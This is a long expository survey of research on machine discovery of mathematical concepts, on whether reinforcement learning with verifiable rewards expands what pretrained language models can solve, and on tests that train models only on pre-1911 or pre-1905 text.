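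A library has little chance to help on short problems. Suppose a longer task needs five functions, and the model writes each one correctly in one attempt out of ten. If it has to write all five at once, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If it can test each function separately and keep those that work, it needs about 50 attempts in total. Silva found the same advantage when a score improves with each correct part of a program. The stored functions only save work, but they can save enough for the agent to finish a task it otherwise wouldn't.

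Later tools in Minecraft depend on earlier ones, which may be why progress levelled off without Voyager's skill library. That experiment doesn't show how many extra attempts would have made up for the missing library. SAGE's test with an empty library held the model's weights fixed but didn't compare success over a growing number of attempts. To find out whether a library lets an agent solve new tasks or only saves it work, researchers would need to hold the weights fixed and compare success as attempts increase, on unfamiliar tasks that build on each other. They would also need to count the work of building the library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) leaves open whether an agent could get the same benefit just by remembering one successful attempt.

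Instead of giving a model a library of skills, one can let it reason for longer. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Learning by Doing*, using a commercial skill service run by their company, Zep AI. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted the tasks, the service turned its successes into skills, and weaker models then attempted the same tasks. On a benchmark of office work, GPT-6 Luna solved 37.9 per cent of tasks with skills and little reasoning, compared with 33.3 per cent with maximum reasoning and no skills. The other two models also did better with skills and little reasoning on this benchmark, but only one of the three did so on banking tasks. Most of the gain came on tasks that Claude had already solved, so the skills mainly passed on a stronger model's solutions.

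In a separate experiment, the service wrote 22 skills from a small model's own practice games in ALFWorld, and the model used them in new games. When the model's instructions included one worked example, often of the wrong kind, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent. With an example of the right kind, the model solved 74.6 per cent of games without skills and 82.8 per cent with them. A single well-chosen example could therefore have produced much of the larger gain without the skills.

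Skills can also store facts that the model can't work out. In the banking tasks, some tools had names ending in numbers that the agent couldn't guess and had to look up in a collection of documents. The skills contained these names, and Chalef and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from the names rather than the procedures.

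## Programs that invent mathematical concepts today

A benchmark can show whether a stored skill helps an agent, but a program that repeats AM's task has no such check because nobody has given it a problem to solve. Language models have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, but people had already stated those problems, so the models didn't have to decide what to define. (Their proofs may still have needed new concepts.) Newer programs that do have to decide what to define can use automatic provers, which AM lacked, and some learn their own ratings of what is interesting.

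### From HR to FERMAT

HR, the program that found primes by counting divisors, stores each concept as a table of examples. In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe eight production rules that each make a new table from one or two old ones. When two definitions give the same table, HR conjectures that they are equivalent and passes the conjecture to a theorem prover. If the prover finds no proof, another program searches for a counterexample.

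HR found all of AM's types of number and more than 50 known integer sequences. It also defined numbers that are divisible by their count of divisors, such as 12, which has six. Colton and colleagues thought these "refactorable" numbers were new, then discovered that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. In group theory, HR found nine of 20 textbook definitions. Seven of the others needed better handling of subgroups, and four used concepts from outside the field, so a longer search with the same rules and data would probably not have helped.

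FERMAT, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, generalises HR. It stores a theory as a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with arrows showing which items were built from which. Each definition has a formula, lists of examples and non-examples, and, where possible, a program that tests it.

One of FERMAT's nine rules for making definitions, Exists, puts "there is a" in front of a chosen variable. Suppose product(d, q, n) holds when d · q = n. Applying Exists to q gives

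divides(d, n): ∃q (d · q = n)

This is the definition of "divides" from the small number language. The table shows how a few other rules lead from the successor operation to primes.

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MapIterate | Successor | Addition (take the successor n times) |
| MapIterate | Addition, starting from 0 | Multiplication |
| Exists | Multiplication | "Divides" |
| Size | "Divides" | The number of divisors of n |
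| Specialize | Number of divisors, set to 2 | Primes |

The remaining rules combine definitions, set two variables equal, negate a definition, add "for every", or turn an example into a concept. MapIterate is especially important because no first-order formula built from zero, successor and equality can define addition. FERMAT's designers used this rule to supply recursion, much as DreamCoder's designers used the Y combinator.

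Four more rules produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only certain listed items do (for example, that 2 is the only even prime). FERMAT gives each conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, for up to two seconds. Z3 may prove it, find a counterexample or run out of time. AM could only check its conjectures against examples.

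### Learning which concepts to pursue

To choose among the many possible rule applications, FERMAT scores its definitions, picks some that score well and tries a random selection of the steps available from them. It then scores the result of each step and chooses one of the steps, favouring those with high-scoring results.

People wrote HR's scoring formulas, and its user set their weights. EvoAbstract, developed by Tsoukalas and colleagues, has the language model GPT-4o-mini write the scoring programs instead. The model is given some successful programs and writes a new one, which then guides 16 one-minute runs of FERMAT. The new program's fitness is the average number of items these runs find from a list of known mathematics. Every eighth round, a language model also picks out calculations worth reusing from the best programs and stores them as named subroutines. One of these compares the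 number of examples with the number of non-examples, much like HR's applicability score. Another measures the variety of rules used to build a concept.

The table shows the average number of listed items found per run. The list has 180 items for number theory and 67 for a finite field, here a number system with 27 elements. The richer start includes addition, multiplication and "divides".

| Source of the scores | Zero, successor and equality | Richer start | Finite field |
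|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's best single measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolution without subroutines | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

HR's best measure, which favours concepts built in few steps, barely improved when it started with more primitives. The evolved programs found more than twice as many items with the extra primitives as without them, so the additions helped much more when the program chose well among them.

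The benefit of the subroutines is doubtful. They helped from only one of the three starting points, and the four searches from that point gave very different results. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the subroutines speed up early progress but later cause "lock-in", in which the language model struggles to write programs that differ enough from earlier ones.

The gain from evolution is large, but the scoring programs were selected and evaluated on the same list, so they may have adapted to its contents. FERMAT's rules for definitions and conjectures can also derive every item on the list, and the designers included several versions of some concepts. Even so, the best result was 24 of 180. In the finite field, the evolved programs led FERMAT to define adding an element to itself three times, but it never conjectured that the result is always zero.

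EvoAbstract therefore learns the judgement, while the production rules, the procedure for choosing steps and the reward for finding known human concepts stay fixed. Tsoukalas and colleagues leave open how a program could create its own production rules. Lenat faced a similar problem when he tried to make AM write heuristics.

### Euler's polyhedra

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to do without a list of target concepts. They tested whether a program rewarded mainly for making statements that a prover could prove would recover an important idea in topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending.

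In 1758, Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame made from four straight pieces has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, because the frame has a hole through it. Mathematicians later explained the difference with homology, which uses algebra to describe features such as holes. It gives each surface three Betti numbers. For surfaces like these, b₀ counts the separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes, and b₂ counts the hollow spaces inside. They satisfy

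V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

The cube has Betti numbers 1, 0 and 1, and the frame has 1, 2 and 1.

The system's data came from surfaces divided into triangles. For each surface, one matrix records how edges connect vertices, and another records how triangles meet along edges. The system received the height and width of each matrix, its rank (the number of independent columns) and its nullity (the width minus the rank). It could combine these with addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality, "and", "not" and "implies". In these terms,

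b₀ = V − rank₁, b₁ = nullity₁ − rank₂, b₂ = nullity₂

A tetrahedron has V = 4, E = 6 and F = 4. Both its matrices have rank 3, and their nullities are 3 and 1, so its Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1, the same as the cube's.

Two agents learn by reinforcement learning. The conjecturing agent controls several copies of a program that searches for short formulas to fit data. Each copy fits its own selection of surfaces, and another copy combines the resulting formulas into one statement. Software translates the statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a prover tries to prove it. The conjecturing agent earns its largest reward for a proved statement that passes some checks that it isn't trivial, and a small reward for longer statements. The skeptical agent loses points when a proof succeeds. It controls how much weight each surface gets, so it can hide the tori (surfaces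 with one hole) and later bring them back as counterexamples.

Aggarwal and colleagues counted the concept as recovered if the system related V − E + F to the Betti numbers. One statement that met this criterion, from data that included surfaces in several pieces, amounts to "if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁", a special case of the equation above. The system produced it as a relation between ranks, nullities, heights and widths, and the researchers recognised what it meant, much as Lenat had recognised AM's bags of T's as numbers.

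They then removed parts of the system and tested it on spheres and tori. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of all statements that used each quantity, and the last column shows the percentage of proved statements that used either.

| Version | b₁ | V − E + F | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for proofs | 3.2 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
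| No skeptical agent | 4.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Full system | 5.7 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| Full system, random errors in the proof score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 7.8 |

The reward for proofs made the system use b₁ more often but had almost no effect on its use of V − E + F. That fits the history, since mathematicians developed Betti numbers while trying to explain and prove a pattern Euler had noticed in examples. The skeptical agent had the largest effect on the proved statements.

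b₁ is easier to reach than the zeros in the first row suggest. b₁ = 0 means nullity₁ = rank₂, and there are only 28 ways to set two of the eight supplied quantities equal, so an exhaustive search would find it almost immediately. Haase made the same observation about multiplication in AM. The agents added a tendency to pick out this equality and use it. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that describing polyhedra with this kind of algebra was itself a breakthrough, and that their experiments may not fully control for it.

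They also gave language models the same data in unlabelled columns and asked for an interesting formula. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in none, although both had learned about homology in training. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. Six more of Astra's answers mentioned relevant ideas, but too briefly to count. The test was stricter for the language models in one respect, because they had to explain what the data meant.

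### What mathematicians single out

A program without a list of targets could still learn from mathematicians' past choices. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested how predictable these choices are in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Gangloff looked at theorems that contributors had marked as main results, theorems on curated lists and named theorems. A statistical model predicted these choices from features such as proof length and how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on.

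The table gives the probability that each method ranks a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same subfield. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
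| Language model that sees the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| All those features and the language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A theorem's later use added nothing to what the other features already predicted. A single set of weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice. It favoured theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on several subfields. A program could therefore learn a fairly general way to rank theorems and apply it as soon as it proves one, without waiting to see how the theorem is used.

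Concepts are much harder to judge in advance. When Gangloff predicted which definitions contributors had marked as important, the features available at the start scored 0.61, the language model 0.55, and later use 0.68. A definition's form did not improve predictions of its future use once the model included how much people already used it. Colton, Bundy and Walsh had already noted in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that programs often have to judge a concept immediately, although its real value may become clear much later.

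Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. This is sensible but inefficient, because surplus concepts hinder the program, as they did when FERMAT reached primes. A program would also have to work with each definition long enough to find its uses, and then discard most of those it tried.

Choosing between similar versions of a theorem is also difficult. Gangloff had a language model write variants of known theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. This small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant missing from the training data. This matters for a program like FERMAT, which can reach the same idea by many routes.

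### The four limits since AM

Limited expressive span did not stop AM, and it isn't the main obstacle for FERMAT in number theory, because FERMAT's rules can build both addition and multiplication. The homology system has a much narrower language. Its arithmetic and logical symbols can state Betti numbers but cannot express homology itself, which is a construction on spaces. The system also lacks closure, because it builds every statement from the same supplied quantities, whereas AM and FERMAT can use a new concept to define the next one.

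Reusing concepts also keeps descriptions short in AM and FERMAT, but neither gets a direct reward for this, and the homology system's small reward favours longer statements. According to Gangloff, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that a discovery program should justify its selections, for instance by how much a result shortens the proofs of other results. That would apply the criterion behind library learning to the choice of theorems.

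Comparing how far the programs got is harder, because AM began with far more concepts than FERMAT and had hundreds of heuristics. AM reached Goldbach's conjecture, while FERMAT stopped just short of primes when given its smallest set of starting concepts. The newer results are more modest than AM's best run, but they are averages over many runs, and the experiments show which parts of each program mattered.

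The way these programs judge concepts has changed the most since AM. Colton and colleagues found that 33 of AM's 43 heuristics for rating concepts only passed on interest from elsewhere, so the theory tended to grow around any concept a user named. EvoAbstract learns its ratings from a list that people compiled. The homology system needs neither a list of target concepts nor a user's guidance during a run, although its designers influence what it finds through their choice of examples. When they added Klein bottles, which are one-sided surfaces with different Betti numbers, to the spheres and tori, the system used Betti numbers far more often.

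## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the pretrained model

The system that recovered Betti numbers used reinforcement learning to choose among statements its language could already express. Reinforcement learning also helps pretrained language models solve many more mathematics and programming problems on the first try, but researchers disagree about whether it extends what the models can do.

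The dispute involves three different claims about reinforcement learning:

- No new answers: with enough attempts, the base model solves every problem that the trained model solves.
- No new skills: the trained model can't combine operations in any way that the base model couldn't.
- No new concepts: the trained model has no internal features that the base model lacked.

A model can learn a new skill without becoming able to solve any new problems, for example by learning a shorter method for problems it could already solve.

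### Learning only from sampled answers

When a program can check the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each answer gets a score r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, training changes the weights in this direction:

∇J = average over sampled answers y of r(y) · ∇ log π(y)

J is the model's average score, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely. Wrong answers add nothing to the average, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong.

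A common method called GRPO weights each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every weight is 0.

Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts. If training takes 64 samples on each of 10,000 such problems, the expected number of successes is

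64 × 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.64

The chance of even one success in the whole run is about 47 per cent. If the model solved these problems once in a hundred attempts, the same run would give it 6,400 successes to learn from.

The usual reply is that the model can learn from easier problems first. Suppose the success rate of one in a million comes from six steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. An easier problem that needs only one of these steps yields about six successes in 64 samples, which is plenty to learn from. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will get all six right in 53 per cent of attempts (0.9⁶), without having sampled a correct solution to the harder problems during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* relies on a similar idea.

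This calculation assumes that the model already succeeds at each step occasionally, and that it still does the steps well when it combines them. If it can't do one of the six steps at all, its chance of success stays at zero however much it practices the other five.

### Measuring what a model can solve

Researchers usually test for new answers with pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimate is

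pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of four answers is correct, there are six ways to choose two of them, and three of the six miss the correct one. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 0.5.

A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse at large k. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
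|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check a hundred answers and keep a correct one.

### Gains and losses at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with k up to 128 or 1,024 on the mathematics benchmarks. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. The table shows the percentage of held-out competition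 problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved as training continued.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed.

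With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems. For most of the problems the base model had solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They may have been generous, since one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning writes 1924 instead of 2024 and 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel. The base models also caught up in programming, where luck is a less likely explanation because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

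AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so reinforcement learning doesn't always need human examples. Yue and colleagues argue that language is different because there are vastly more possible outputs. They say a model needs pretraining to succeed at all, but afterwards most samples that depart from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense and score zero. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate at every k they tested, so the base model could learn new solutions when a stronger model supplied them.

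ProRL, a 2025 method that trains models for much longer than usual, is a prominent challenge to this view. Its starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Many methods penalise a model for moving too far from a fixed reference copy, but ProRL periodically resets the reference so the model can keep changing. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that prolonged training expands what the model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model.

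Four of those developers also co-wrote a more pessimistic study, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It compared ProRL models with their starting model question by question, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts depending on the benchmark. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

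A model that solves a question on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a given set of 8,192. Some of the gains and losses are therefore probably due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The table shows the first ProRL model's results on two kinds of puzzle, in per cent.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
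|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12 | 96 |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

ProRL was still ahead on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts. Prolonged training can therefore produce new answers, at least within these budgets, but in this comparison it lost more answers than it gained.

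The losses may come partly from how developers run the training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances of solving other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same set of problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

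Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. They scored wrong answers as −1 instead of 0, so training could make the sampled wrong answers less likely and leave more probability for other answers, even though the formula above seems to rule out this improvement. The model could probably already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a problem with a 1 per cent success rate has a 92 per cent chance of producing eight failures in a row.

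They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some previously unsolved problems, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that pass@1 can rise while the model loses the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only rarely, and proposes a method to preserve that ability.

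### Combining functions

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model solved a problem with a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested for new skills with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One removes repeated letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another adds a reversed copy, turning "tihes" into "tihessehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the names what they did.

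Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what individual functions do. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. They tested the model on functions left out of this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on problems with three functions, and from 1 to 15 per cent on problems with four, although the model had trained on at most two. Reinforcement learning on single functions hardly helped with longer problems, and neither did rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct answers.

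On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that a trained model's lead shrinks as k grows. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used problems that the base models could already solve with enough attempts, which left little room for new skills. The lead also shrank in their own experiment on problems with one or two functions.

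The model's learned skill at combining functions also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. The improvement appeared only if the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

This is good evidence that the model gained a skill it lacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that the original Llama model lacked it. The original model had probably seen many nested functions in its pretraining data. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, and afterwards most of its errors on three-function problems came from ignoring how the functions were combined. Reinforcement learning may have partly undone a habit that the first stage created.

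Other experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to longer chains if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, but had no effect otherwise.
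- Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, gave models of up to 32 billion parameters 119 operations for transforming grids. With 64 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning preserved the depth of combination that the models had learned from examples but did not increase it.

The choice of training problems explains some of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues note that *OMEGA* gave the models no incentive to combine their skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills. *Select and Improve* did train on combinations, but these had three to five parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with two. Longer problems give an untrained model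 fewer successes to learn from, which may be why the model in *Select and Improve* made no progress.

### Changing what the model learned first

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new when nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. Some researchers therefore vary that data and observe how the results of reinforcement learning change.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models with similarly low initial scores on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B only 30 per cent. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked from failed attempts,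 set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

After Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on a few examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, while meaningless filler text of the same length did not help. The habits therefore mattered, rather than correct solutions or extra length.

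They then looked for the same habits in mathematical web pages. They made one set of documents that contained the habits and another that mostly lacked them, and had the same language model rewrite both as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama again matched Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved only a little after the second. Both sets had the same format and amount of text, so this is strong evidence that habits from pretraining affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained models could solve puzzles that their base models would never solve, because Gandhi and colleagues measured accuracy and not pass@k at large k.

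Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did test this. They built models of 100 million parameters from scratch, using artificial arithmetic word problems, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used harder or easier sets, and the results depended on the difficulty:

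- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, whichever set they used for training.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations.
- The gains disappeared if the training problems were already familiar or far too hard.

These results fit both sides of the dispute. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on familiar kinds of math and programming problems, many of which a base model can already solve with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues chose problems just beyond what their model could do. The results also support the calculation with six steps, since practice on moderately difficult problems helped the models solve harder ones that they had almost never solved before.

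In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. For one kind of story, pretraining included only simple problems with two operations. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve harder problems of that kind, but at 1 per cent it succeeded even with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include enough of the basic pieces, though not the harder solutions. In a data set of 10 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is about 10 million tokens, so a few mentions of an idea may not be enough.

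Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, an extra stage before reinforcement learning in which the model predicts text from a narrower set of problems. With the same total compute, adding this stage gave better results on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

### Shortcuts as new definitions

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check every step their model took. They pretrained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single symbol, rewarding only the final result. The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems.

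At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels with only 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts. For instance, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", which does the work of two rules:

bae → bc → a

The model first became better at single rules and only later began to use shortcuts, which it then reused on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid because the method imitates everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures.

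Pretraining mattered here too, because the model learned shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the overall share of reductions the same but made them less likely to follow one another, far fewer shortcuts appeared.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logical circuits. On four levels of problems that were too long to solve step by step, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40, with 16 attempts per problem. The version it started from rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, since the part in brackets is always false. Nobody had demonstrated or required this rule during training, and the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

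These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning adds no new skills. They also show that reinforcement learning produces new answers within the length limit, but that limit makes the base model look weaker. If allowed to write more, the base model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time.

Each shortcut in the string experiment is an explicit definition, like a function in DreamCoder's library, because "bae → a" can be replaced with the two original rules. Reinforcement learning therefore let the model solve more problems without expanding what the rules could express. However, the shortcuts are stored in the network's weights, so the model can use them without retrieving them from a library.

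### Testing for new concepts

None of these experiments shows that reinforcement learning gave a language model a new concept, meaning a new internal feature. Yuan and colleagues studied combinations of functions they had already taught the model, and Zhang and colleagues studied longer chains of familiar arithmetic. Qwen3-4B may have learned the rule about exclusive-or from its pretraining data, even though Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the circuit operations unfamiliar symbols.

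The other side has little direct evidence either. Yue and colleagues found that a base model assigned high probability to solutions written by its trained version, but they checked only two competition problems. Two models can also assign high probability to the same text through different internal computations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that training changed their final outputs rather than how they represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This is evidence that training did not create one kind of new concept, but it might still change other features.

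A better test would compare a model's features before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could adapt the novelty score used for AlphaZero, which measured whether activity patterns from human games could reproduce a concept. They would test whether activity patterns from the base model could reproduce a feature of the trained model. They would also need to show that the feature helps the trained model solve problems, because a change inside a network may not affect its answers.

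Model size also limits the conclusions about answers and skills. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and the test of prolonged training used models with only 1.5 billion. Larger models may have more of the basic pieces that reinforcement learning needs, but they may also already solve more of the test problems, leaving fewer new answers to find. It is still unknown whether prolonged training would produce a net increase in the number of problems the strongest current models can solve.

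## Tests of concepts that were absent from the training data

It is hard to show that a language model has formed a new concept if its training data may already contain it. One solution is to train a model only on text written before anyone had the concept and see whether the model arrives at it.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this test for general intelligence in February 2026. Developers would train an AI system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), Hassabis says that today's systems couldn't do it and that success is probably a few years away.

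To pass, the system would have to produce something equivalent to Einstein's field equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of whatever is in them. Einstein's route to these equations began with a simpler idea. In Newton's physics, a falling object obeys

mᵢ · a = m_g · g

Here mᵢ measures how strongly the object resists acceleration, and m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory doesn't require the two masses to be equal, but experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. Einstein explained the agreement with the equivalence principle, which holds that a person in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration.

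A training cutoff of 1911 makes rediscovering general relativity an easier test than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. A system trained on German physics journals up to 1911 could therefore have learned the principle from them, and would only have to find the mathematics that turns it into a full theory. A cutoff of 1906 would also test whether the system could find the principle.

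### GPT-1900 and its successors

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built models for a similar test. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. *GPT-1905*, which Hla published under the name mhla, describes a second model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon.

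Hla prepared versions of GPT-1900 for physics. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla further pretrained the base for these versions on physics texts from before 1905, then trained it on about 32,000 example conversations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla then trained with reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. Hla chose these observations, so the model didn't have to identify which puzzles were important.

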